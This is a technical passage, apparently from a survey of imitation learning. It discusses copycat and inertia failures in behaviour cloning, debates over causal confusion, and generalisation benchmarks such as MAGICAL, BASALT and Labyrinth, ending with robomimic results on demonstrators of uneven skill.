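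Heavy traffic on familiar streets lowered success more than an unfamiliar town without traffic did. The empty new town was also easier in unfamiliar weather than in familiar weather, so changing more conditions does not always make driving harder. The same policy scored much higher on CARLA's original benchmark, with 90% success among moving cars and pedestrians in the new town and weather. That benchmark had fewer cars and pedestrians, and an episode counted as a success even if the car hit something on the way.

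The CARLA100 dataset contains 100 hours of driving by an autopilot program that read the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians from the simulator. The team sometimes pushed the program's steering off course and kept its corrections in the data. Pomerleau's 1991 recordings came from a human driver. Human recordings would probably also contain the bias that caused problems here, because people wait at red lights too.

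That bias is the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next, so a policy that sees its own speed can learn that zero speed means no throttle. Once the car stops, it may never start moving again. The team counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car ran out of time and had been stationary with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds.

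More data made this worse. When the training data grew from 10 to 100 hours, success in the empty new town with new weather fell from 91% to 55%, and the share of episodes that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. Success under the training conditions barely changed, from 97% to 96%, so testing only under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. The larger dataset did help slightly in the empty new town under familiar weather.

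CILRS partly addresses the problem with an extra output that predicts the car's speed from the image. This pushes the network to use visual signs of speed, such as open road or a traffic light, rather than the speed reading. In the empty new town with new weather, success was 90% with this output and 66% without it. Some cars got stuck even with the extra output.

The random seed also had a large effect. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one tended to run into the cars ahead and the other kept stopping for no reason. Codevilla and colleagues report a 42% variance in success rate in dense traffic over twelve training runs, and they interpret this as the amount by which success can change. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced the variance only to 38% in dense traffic, but from 23% to 4% in the empty town. The published NoCrash scores have margins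 of mostly one to five points, but those come from three runs of the benchmark and cover only randomness in the simulator.

### The copycat problem

Most tasks have no brake light in view, but any policy with a memory can still work out its own last action from recent observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting fault the copycat problem. Their example is a driver who brakes for many steps at a red light, then accelerates for many steps once it turns green. A policy that always repeats its previous action predicts the driver's action correctly at every step except the one where the light changes, but on the road it would wait at the light forever.

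To detect copying, they trained a small network to guess a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If the guesses are more accurate for the clone than for the demonstrator, the clone is repeating itself too much. They used six simulated bodies and hid all velocities, so a single frame could not show how the body was moving. The demonstrators were machine-trained policies.

The clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's in all six tasks. The prediction error was 8 times smaller on Hopper and 38 times smaller on Humanoid. The clones that repeated themselves most also tended to earn the smallest share of the demonstrator's reward. One simulated walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement. Memory still helped overall. On that walking task, a policy that saw two frames earned a reward of 592, compared with 363 for a policy that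 saw one frame and 2,428 for the demonstrator.

Their remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to prevent this. The second network also receives the next action, so the policy only has to discard information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one. With an added penalty on the amount of information the policy uses, the walker's reward rose from 592 to 1,296. For policies that work from images, the improvement was not significant.

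A comparison on Hopper shows how misleading offline loss can be. Without the information penalty, the remedy had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting held-out actions, but its reward was higher, at 683 compared with 293.

### Feedback or hidden causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the problem is feedback rather than causal confusion. When a policy brakes once by mistake, that mistake becomes part of its next input and it brakes again, so the error compounds from one step to the next. In statistics, a confounder distorts an association by influencing both sides of it, and the distortion persists when the confounder is unrecorded. In the tasks of de Haan and colleagues, however, the policy's input contained everything relevant, including the previous action, so a flexible enough policy with unlimited recordings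 of every situation would learn the demonstrator's rule.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases, and predict a different cure for each:

- In the easy case, some available policy matches the demonstrator exactly. Enough data and a large enough network solve the problem.
- In the "Goldilocks" case, no available policy matches exactly, but the demonstrator occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, cloning adds a cost of at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller (with T, u and ε as in the DAgger analysis). A simulator can show where the learner goes, and giving more weight to recordings from those states removes the factor C, provided the weights are accurate.
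- In the hard case, the learner reaches states that the demonstrator never visits. Only further help from an expert is sure to work.

They also found that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly matched the demonstrator on most of the standard control tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 4,605 against the demonstrator's 4,487. When they repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, they got reasonable results with better optimisation and other network types. This weakens the evidence from the 2019 toy tasks, but it doesn't explain the NoCrash result, where a large network with ten times the data got stuck more often.

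The rival view concerns information missing from the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) studies learners whose sensors differ from the expert's. If a driver pulls over on hearing a siren but the dataset has no sound, many rules may fit the video equally well, and a thousand more hours of silent video may not show which is right. The paper's test uses a diagram of what influences what to determine whether imitation can succeed. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to tasks with many decisions.

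If hidden causes are to blame, better sensors, experiments or extra assumptions might help, but a bigger network and more of the same recordings won't. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) rely on extra assumptions. They use the earlier history of a rollout as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that affects the present observation but is unrelated to the hidden noise.

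The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning can fail even with infinite data when a cause is hidden. The remaining question is whether the demonstrator in each dataset used something the policy can't see. That is quite possible with CARLA100, since the autopilot had the simulator's own data and the policy had one camera.

### Longer memory and larger scale, 2025–2026

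By 2025, many robot policies avoided the copycat problem by having almost no memory, but such policies fail at tasks that require it, such as moving exactly two scoops of something. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the copying test on three robomimic tasks with human demonstrations, this time predicting each action from the one before it. Regression policies, which output a single predicted action, still repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, with actions that depended on earlier ones 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did.

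Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so that it had to retain them. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, this policy averaged 70% success. Policies without history averaged 15%, and policies with history but without the extra training scored near zero on three of the four tasks.

Predicting past actions may not account for all of the gain. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), all the basic policies predicted past actions, and longer memory still didn't always help them. Part of the benefit came from another step in the original method, which trains the image-processing layers on short histories and then freezes them. Torne and colleagues had presented that step as a way to save computing time. The retest used a different network design, so it isn't an exact replication.

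Scale is the other possible remedy. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of people playing 3D video games, drawn from a collection of more than 8,300 hours. They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem, in which deeper networks learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule solves the task.

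For the real games, they replaced about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the policy's output changed. The output of a policy that only copied its past actions would not change. The change grew with model size and with data, except in the smallest dataset. This is good evidence that larger policies rely more on the screen, but they could be relying on the wrong cue. For example, a policy that relied on a brake light drawn on the screen might also score well.

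*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) tests imitation with unlimited data. Its robot-arm benchmark, OCBench, generates new demonstrations throughout training, using scripted demonstrators with human-like habits, including mistakes and recoveries. Giving a policy its previous 24 observations lowered its prediction error but could still reduce its success. Overfitting can't be the reason, because the data never repeat. The policy may copy its last action, or a larger input may differ from the training data in more ways, and Park and Levine leave both explanations open. Unlimited data doesn't rule out the feedback account either, because these demonstrators keep to narrow paths.

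They also reproduced, on a smaller scale, Codevilla and colleagues' puzzling result that more data can lower success. On one task, 50,000 demonstrations gave slightly lower success than 10,000 from the same script, and a network four times larger didn't change that. Codevilla and colleagues had blamed a lack of diversity in the larger dataset, but here the two datasets differed only in size. In another test, just rescaling some input coordinates barely changed the offline losses but substantially changed the success rate.

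Some shortcuts are built into the training problem, so scale cannot remove them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a network that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its own input, so copying is the correct solution however much data there is. The paper groups together inertia, copycat behaviour and robot policies that ignore their instructions, and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

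## Testing whether a policy learned the demonstrator's goal: MAGICAL and BASALT, from 2020

### Good scores without the goal

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) argue in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* that most tests of imitation learning ran the policy in the same environment that had produced the demonstrations. Such a test rewards precise reproduction and shows little about whether the policy would pursue the demonstrator's goal anywhere else. Codevilla and colleagues, for example, would have missed their stalled cars if they had tested only in the training town and weather. Many of the standard tasks also came from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, and had trivial goals, such as running forward.

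Gavenski and Rodrigues later measured how well a policy can score by only reproducing recorded actions. In MountainCar, they recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it blindly in 100 new episodes. The average reward was −104.9, above the −110 at which researchers count the task as solved. On Hopper, they looked up the recorded state closest to the current one and repeated the expert's action from it. This earned 3,530 points, against 3,536 for the expert. A policy can therefore score well on either task without learning anything except the recordings.

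Some researchers had already tested policies on altered tasks, for example by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged creature. But each group made its own alterations, so the results were hard to compare.

### One setting for learning, many for testing

MAGICAL takes place in a flat, square workspace where a small robot with a gripper drives and pushes blocks. The blocks come in four shapes and four colours, and coloured rectangles on the floor serve as goal regions. The policy receives four small images covering the last half-second and chooses among 18 combinations of driving, turning and gripping. Toyer and colleagues kept the controls simple so that people could give demonstrations with an ordinary keyboard.

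There are eight tasks:

- MoveToCorner: push the only block to the diagonally opposite corner.
- MoveToRegion: drive into the goal region and stay there.
- MatchRegions: push every block of the region's colour into the region, and no others.
- MakeLine: arrange all the blocks in a line.
- FindDupe: find a copy of the block that is already in the region and push it in too.
- FixColour: each region holds one block; push out the one whose colour doesn't match its region.
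- ClusterColour and ClusterShape: sort a jumble of blocks into groups by colour or by shape.

The team recorded 25 demonstrations of each task, all from the same starting arrangement, but deliberately varied their strategies, for example by building the clusters in a different order or in different places.

In MAGICAL, a program scores each rollout from 0 to 1 at the end. All rollouts of a task have the same length, because an early ending could reveal the goal. MAGICAL tests each policy on up to seven variants of its task, most of which change one aspect of the scene. Later tests of large robot models use the same method.

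Toyer and colleagues mainly compared behaviour cloning (BC) with GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had introduced. GAIL trains two networks against each other. The policy acts in the environment, while a discriminator receives observation-action pairs from both the policy and the demonstrator and estimates the probability D that a pair came from the policy. The discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and the policy learns, by reinforcement learning, to make this harder. With π for the policy and π* for the demonstrator, the two networks look for a solution to

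$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where H is the randomness of the policy's actions and λ sets how strongly training encourages it. If λ is zero, the ideal solution is a policy that meets the same situations as the demonstrator and acts in the same way, in the same proportions. Because the policy practises in states that it reaches itself, it can learn to correct its own errors, which cloning can't teach without examples. In Ho and Ermon's tests on simulated bodies, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance from few demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice as learning the task from the true reward. It still aims to match the demonstrator only where the demonstrator worked, so it has no built-in answer to a new arrangement of blocks.

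### One task through its variants

In MatchRegions, the score is the share of matching blocks that end up in the region, multiplied by the share of blocks in the region that match. If the region ends up with two of the three matching blocks and one wrong one, the score is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44.

| Setting | What changes | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Jitter | All objects and the robot shift or turn slightly, by up to 5% of the possible range | 0.69 | 0.92 |
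| Layout | Everything moves to a random place, and the region changes size | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Colour | Colours | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Shape | The blocks' shapes | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| CountPlus | The number of blocks, along with their shapes, colours and positions | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| All | All of the above together | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Neither policy showed the collapse on Jitter that would mean it had memorised a sequence of movements, and both also handled slightly different friction. They were therefore using the images to correct small deviations.

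MAGICAL's Layout test changes the arrangement of objects but keeps the goal, colours and physics the same. The behavioural cloning (BC) policy lost nine-tenths of its score on this test because its movements worked only when the objects were arranged roughly as they were in the demonstrations.

The Colour variant leaves the blocks in place but changes which of them belong in the region. A policy that pushes the usual blocks regardless of colour could earn some credit, because some of those blocks may happen to match. The scores of 0.42 and 0.31 therefore don't necessarily show that the policies partly learned the rule.

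Success on Shape is just as hard to interpret. Shape is irrelevant to this task, so a policy that has learned this will do well, but so will one that follows its usual route regardless of what the blocks look like. The variant is more informative in ClusterShape, where the task is to sort blocks by shape. BC's score there fell from 0.35 to 0.01 when the shapes changed. The policy had apparently learned where to push particular blocks, but not how to sort them by shape.

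CountPlus changes both the number of blocks and their positions. Moving the blocks was enough to ruin the BC score, so a low CountPlus score is not evidence that a policy has trouble with more or fewer blocks.

### Results across the eight tasks

Each training run used 10 of the 25 demonstrations. The team trained every method five times per task with different random seeds, and ran each resulting policy 100 times on every variant. These are the average scores:

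| Method | Demonstration | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BC, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BC, fixed view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BC, multi-task | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
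| GAIL, fixed view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GAIL, multi-task | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

New positions hurt performance the most. In FixColour, the robot drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. New colours hurt performance more than new shapes did, which surprised the team. When an object had an unfamiliar colour, some policies froze and others drove the wrong way.

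The columns don't all cover the same tasks. MoveToCorner, one of the easiest, has no Layout variant. On the seven tasks that do have one, BC's average falls from 0.59 in the demonstration setting to 0.14 in the Layout variant, and GAIL's falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

Some tasks were also too hard even in the demonstration setting. Toyer and colleagues wanted existing methods to be able to solve every task there, so that only generalisation would be difficult, but on ClusterColour BC scored 0.16 and GAIL 0.12. Their scores of 0.01 on its Layout variant add very little evidence about generalisation, since they had learned hardly any skill to transfer.

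The remaining rows of the table show the results of changing the training. Augmentation alters the training images at random, here with small shifts, rotations of up to five degrees, noise and slight colour changes. The altered images keep the recorded action, unlike Pomerleau's shifted road images. Augmentation helped BC a lot on Jitter and hardly at all on Layout. Nearly all of the gain came from the shifts and rotations, and altering the colours did little even for the Colour variant.

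The camera view mattered more for new positions. By default, the image moves and turns with the robot (an egocentric view). When a fixed view of the whole workspace was used instead, the Layout scores fell almost to zero. Scores on the Colour variant rose slightly for BC and more for GAIL, so neither view is better for every kind of change.

In multi-task training, one network learns all eight tasks, with a separate last layer for each. Scores on the Colour test, which uses new colours, fell even though the network sees more colours in training. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to recognise which task it was doing. The multi-task runs also used the same total amount of training as the single-task runs, so each task got about an eighth as much. That could explain some of the fall, especially for GAIL, whose score dropped by almost half in the demonstration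 setting.

### Wrong goal or weak learner?

Ten demonstrations from one starting arrangement are consistent with many goals. In MoveToRegion, the demonstrator always drives to a region of the same colour in the same place. The goal could be to reach the region, that colour or that spot. All three would produce the same demonstrations, so a policy could learn any of them and get a perfect score in the demonstration setting.

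How well GAIL's policies generalised on this task depended heavily on the camera view used in training. After training on the same recordings, they scored 1.00 in the demonstration setting with either view. With the egocentric view, they scored 0.71 on Layout and 0.40 on Colour. With the fixed view, they scored 0.08 on Layout and 0.95 on Colour. The egocentric policies depended more on the region's colour, and the fixed-view policies depended more on the positions.

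A policy that has learned the wrong goal can still work perfectly in the demonstrator's own surroundings, so no number of extra demonstrations from the same arrangement would expose the error. In causal confusion, by contrast, relying on the wrong cue causes failures even in those surroundings, as soon as the policy acts for itself.

A low score on a test variant may therefore reflect ambiguous demonstrations or a weak learner. To limit this ambiguity, Toyer and colleagues required that a person who watched a handful of demonstrations should be able to infer the goal well enough to solve the variants, and they chose starting arrangements that rule out obvious misreadings. They also left out variants with no clear right answer. For example, MoveToCorner has no Layout variant because, if the block started somewhere else, "push it to the top left corner" and "push it to the opposite side" could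 require different things.

This is a reasonable defence, but Toyer and colleagues report no experiment in which people try it. People also know a great deal that isn't in the recordings, such as that someone sorting objects probably cares about colour or shape rather than exact coordinates. The paper mentions a study in which 14-month-old infants copied actions on objects even when the colour or shape of the objects, or the look of the room, had changed. But those infants had 14 months of experience with objects and people, while the networks were trained from scratch on ten recordings. Toyer and colleagues expect that success will require information about the goal beyond demonstrations of a single task. MAGICAL is thus a fair test of a complete system, including whatever it knew beforehand, but a less fair test of an algorithm that has only the recordings.

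The policies' failures suggest that ambiguity is not the main explanation. A robot that had learned "drive to that spot" would have driven to the original spot after the region moved, but the fixed-view policies often spun in place or got stuck in a corner. Freezing in front of a yellow block doesn't sensibly serve any goal either. Most of these policies seem to have learned movements that worked in one arrangement, rather than a goal they could pursue in another.

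Ambiguous demonstrations would be a more direct problem for better learners, which could competently pursue the wrong goal. Toyer and colleagues point out that an imitator can't get clarification when the demonstrations are ambiguous, which limits how well it can learn the right objective. Interactive methods allow clarification, and a designer can also reduce the ambiguity by varying the scene between demonstrations.

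### BASALT: tasks that no formula can score

MAGICAL's goals are simple enough for a program to check, but a lot of what people want from a machine is not. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a contest built around such goals. It takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore, dig and build in an open world. Contestants submit a trained agent for each of four tasks:

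- FindCave: find a natural cave and end the episode inside it, without digging down from the surface.
- MakeWaterfall: build a beautiful waterfall, then stand somewhere with a good view of it and "take a picture" by ending the episode.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: fence in at least two animals of the same kind next to a village house, without harming the village.
- BuildVillageHouse: build a house in the style of the village, again without harming it, and show it off.

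For each task, contestants get a written description and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. They may also use other kinds of human feedback, or ignore the recordings.

Shah and colleagues chose an open world because in ordinary game environments an agent can do well without learning the goal from demonstrations. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play as intended dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity still get high scores. Other researchers tested GAIL on Hopper with the discriminator's output fixed at a constant, so that the agent received the same reward for every action and no information from the demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it collected more reward the longer it survived. In Minecraft, an agent can survive without completing a task such as making a waterfall.

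BASALT's test worlds come from the same generator as its training worlds but use different seeds, the numbers that determine the terrain. The test layouts are therefore new but typical of those in the demonstrations. The goal is also less ambiguous than in MAGICAL, because no single accidental arrangement appears in all the recordings.

People do the scoring. A judge reads the task description, watches videos of two agents in the same test world and decides which one did better. TrueSkill, a rating system for players of games, turns thousands of these verdicts into a rating x for each agent on each task. The organisers then convert the rating to

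$$\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task, and average the results over the four tasks. The lower limit of 1 stops tiny differences from counting for a lot when all the agents behave alike. A score of zero means average among the agents rated, so a score says how an agent compares with its rivals and not how often it succeeds. Scores from different years aren't comparable.

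### The contests of 2021 and 2022

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the first contest. The top three averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the organisers' behaviour-cloning baseline scored −0.21 (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Repeating the judging could have changed the order of the top three. All three were far worse than people even at finding caves, which was meant to be the easy task, and no team made much progress on building a house.

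The winning team, KAIROS, came first because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its agent learned to walk around by imitation, but a hand-written controller decided when to switch between activities, using a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The second-placed team, obsidian, relied much more heavily on imitation. Its only human data were the supplied demonstrations, and it trained agents on them with IQ-Learn, an algorithm that also lets the agent practise in the game.

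For the second contest, OpenAI supplied VPT, a large model that had already learned to play Minecraft from videos. Entrants could start from an agent that knew how to get around. The new baseline was VPT with further training by behaviour cloning on the task demonstrations. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, also had the judges rate two expert human players and an agent that acted at random:

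| Player | FindCave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Agent acting at random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

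The best agent scored closer to the cloning baseline than to the weaker human. Cloning still did clearly better than acting at random.

The two leading entries make it hard to treat these scores as a measure of what agents learn from demonstrations. GoUp scored 1.11 on the house task, and no other team scored above 0.04. But GoUp's agent built pillars, walls and doors with fixed, hand-programmed sequences of actions, so its understanding of what a house is came from the programmers. The rules allowed this, and the organisers gave separate prizes for interesting research to encourage other approaches.

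UniTeam's agent copied the demonstrations directly. It used VPT to convert the last few frames into a list of numbers, searched the recordings for the most similar moment and repeated what the person had done next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the current scene differed too much from the recorded one. The agent came second overall and was the best entry at finding caves. The test worlds were new, but they resembled the recorded ones closely enough that an agent could place well with human judges by replaying pieces of the recordings.

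Judges called 28% to 44% of the comparisons a draw, depending on the task, compared with 80% the year before. The agents may have become easier to tell apart, but the organisers' switch from contractors to a crowdsourcing platform could also have caused the drop.

### Breaking a verdict into parts

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned the BASALT contest into a permanent benchmark with more detailed information. It includes 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, 361 hours in all, with the keyboard and mouse actions for every frame. It also includes the 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 contest. In each one, the judge explained the choice and answered further questions, such as which player found a cave or seemed more human. These answers can help researchers see what an agent did wrong, which they can't learn just from knowing that another agent did better. A new agent can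 be compared with 17 existing ones, including the two humans, without anyone having to judge the old pairs again.

No algorithm beat the human players on any of these questions. The answers also help distinguish agents that misunderstood the goal from agents that lacked a skill. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the humans' but chose poor locations and took poor pictures, so a simple check for flowing water would have overrated it. In FindCave, it searched in sensible places but struggled to find caves. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was at fault.

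Results on some of the questions need careful interpretation. The random agent does well on causing the least harm, since an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages a village. The dataset also defines success generously. It lists 95% of the demonstrations as successful, but a demonstration qualifies if the player chose to end the episode and didn't die or run out of time, without any check that they completed the task, such as making a waterfall.

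### Labyrinth: test mazes that are certainly new

A new seed generates a new Minecraft world, but it is hard to measure how much that world differs from others. In Gavenski and Rodrigues's Labyrinth benchmark, a program can compare mazes exactly using a hash, a short code that identifies each maze's structure. For mazes of five by five tiles, the benchmark provides 100 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The policy sees an image of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right.

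A program computes the demonstrations as shortest paths, so Labyrinth doesn't test how policies handle the variety in human demonstrations. But the correct move is known for every tile, so researchers can check each of a policy's decisions.

| Method | Training mazes solved | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| BC, small network | 37% | 2% |
| GAIL, small network | 61% | 3% |
| BC, small network, trained ten times longer | 100% | 34% |
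| BC, larger network (ResNet-18) | 100% | 53% |

Poor training explains at least part of the apparent near-total failure to generalise in the first two rows. The BC policy couldn't solve most of its training mazes either, and longer training alone raised its test score from 2% to 34%. Even when a benchmark guarantees that its test is new, the result can be misleading if the policies are badly trained.

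Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that even the larger network did not learn to navigate, because it solved every training maze but only about half of the new ones. That may be too harsh, since solving half of the unseen mazes takes more than recalling the old ones. However, mazes whose hashes prove that their walls differ can still have the same solution, especially if they are small, so a new maze may not require the policy to do anything new. In mazes of four by four tiles, BC did about as well on the test mazes (37%) as on the training mazes (34%).

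The hardest test kept the same walls but moved the start and the goal. In every demonstration, the start was at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. When only the start moved, BC with the small network still solved 40% of the five-by-five mazes and GAIL 68%, slightly more than in training. When the goal moved as well, all six methods that Gavenski and Rodrigues tried scored 0%. Larger networks might do better, but the demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way as MAGICAL's. "Go to the goal tile" and "go to the upper right" both fit every recorded path, and only demonstrations with the goal elsewhere could distinguish the two.

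## Learning from demonstrators of uneven skill, since 2021

The MAGICAL team recorded its own demonstrations, but larger robot datasets need many operators, some of whom will be slow or clumsy. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the robomimic benchmark, which includes demonstrations by operators whose skill levels differ and are known.

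### Six operators with smartphones

Robomimic has five simulated tasks:

- Lift: pick up a small cube.
- Can: move a drinks can from one bin to another.
- Square: fit a square nut over a rod.
- Transport: one arm takes a hammer out of a closed container while another clears rubbish from a bin. The first arm then hands over the hammer, and the second puts it in the bin.
- Tool Hang: slot a hook into a base to make a stand, then hang a wrench on it.

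The operators steered the arms with smartphones while watching video in a browser, some from thousands of miles away. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task except Transport, which needed two people. Every task except Tool Hang also has a set of 300 demonstrations from six operators, two graded better, two okay and two worse. On Square, the worse operators took an average of 357 steps, at 20 steps per second, about twice the better operators' average of 185. Lift and Can also have machine-generated data from reinforcement-learning agents saved at various points in their training, most of which never succeeded.

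Mandlekar and colleagues compared six algorithms that learn only from the recordings. Three of them imitate:

- BC is plain behaviour cloning from the current observation.
- BC-RNN uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Its memory resets every ten steps, or half a second.
- HBC first predicts a situation that the robot should reach soon, then the actions that lead there.

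The other three use offline reinforcement learning. They also receive a reward for each recorded success and learn to estimate how much reward an action will lead to. BCQ chooses the action with the highest estimate among those that resemble recorded ones. CQL keeps its estimates low for actions absent from the recordings. IRIS works like HBC but uses BCQ's estimates to choose the situation to aim for. In principle, these methods should suit mixed data because they can learn which actions led to failure.

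### What uneven skill costs

These are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for policies that received the exact positions of the objects:

| Data | BC | BC-RNN | HBC | BCQ | CQL | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, machine | 65 | 69 | 41 | 75 | 1 | 48 |
| Can, one operator | 95 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 38 | 100 |
| Can, six operators | 86 | 100 | 91 | 63 | 22 | 93 |
| Square, one operator | 79 | 84 | 83 | 50 | 5 | 79 |
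| Square, six operators | 53 | 78 | 61 | 14 | 1 | 53 |
| Transport, one pair | 17 | 71 | 49 | 7 | 0 | 41 |
| Transport, six pairs | 11 | 65 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

Policies trained on the six-operator data did worse on Square and Transport, despite more demonstrations and longer time limits. With camera images instead of exact positions, BC-RNN's score on Transport fell further, from 72% to 42%.

Some of the drop in performance comes from copying poor actions, and some from operators responding differently to the same scene. BC-RNN normally outputs a mixture of five bell curves, which lets it represent several distinct movements. Limiting it to a single movement barely changed its success rate on the Square task when it was trained on one operator's data (84% to 82%), but lowered it from 78% to 58% when it was trained on data from six operators.

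Memory helped most on Transport, the longest task in the table. On Square, half a second of history can show whether the gripper is approaching the nut or backing away after a miss. But adding the gripper's velocity to the input cut BC-RNN's Square score from 84% to 43% with one operator and from 78% to 16% with six. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to information the task doesn't require. Velocity also nearly reveals the last command, so the policy may have learned to copy it, which is known as the copycat problem, but they did not test for this.

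Offline reinforcement learning did well on some machine-generated data and badly on human data. In one test, an operator recorded two attempts at the Can task from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one that threw the can away. The offline reinforcement learning methods BCQ and CQL reached success rates of 45% and 6%, compared with 70% for BC-RNN, an imitation method. BC-RNN reached 97% when trained on 100 good demonstrations alone. In another test, BCQ and BC sampled actions from the same kind of network, but BCQ also used its reward estimates to choose among the samples. BCQ scored 32% on Can and BC scored 95%, so the reward estimates caused the gap.

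Extra demonstrations helped more on some tasks than on others. With 40, 100 and 200 demonstrations from one operator, BC-RNN scored 77%, 97% and 100% on Can, but 39%, 67% and 84% on Square, where a slightly crooked grip can make the nut miss the rod. Newer policies still need many demonstrations to do well on Square. *SegDiff* (2026) lists Diffusion Policy, a widely used generative policy, at 42% on this task with 30 demonstrations, 78% with 100 and 94% with 200.

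### Bad demonstrations or slow ones?

On Square, BC-RNN scored 66% after training on 100 demonstrations from the better operators and 39% after training on 100 from the worse ones. Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' raised BC-RNN's score to 73% but lowered plain BC's from 59% to 47%.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, calculated how many demonstrations from the worse operators it takes to match one from the better operators. On robomimic's Square task, the ratio was 1.55 with the 25-second limit, but 1.11 when policies could run for up to 100 seconds. Policies trained on slow operators are slow too, and many that appeared to fail just needed more time. With 100 demonstrations, the longer limit raised the success rate of policies trained on the worse operators from 35% to 52%, but raised that of policies trained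 on the better operators only from 55% to 57%. On Can, most of the gap between operators remained, and the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61.

Mixing the groups had a separate cost. If each demonstration kept its value in a mixture, a half-and-half set within the 25-second limit would need

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1.55} = 1.22$$

times as many demonstrations as a set from the better operators alone. It actually needed 13% more than that. The extra cost was about the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so late finishes don't explain it. Nor does the fact that the worse operators' longer recordings take up two-thirds of the training samples, because the cost remained when training drew every demonstration equally often.

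With 40 demonstrations, even the two better operators' data produced a worse policy when combined than either operator's data did alone. Guo and colleagues think this may be because two operators can move at different speeds at the same point in a task, an explanation Shi and colleagues proposed for large robot datasets.

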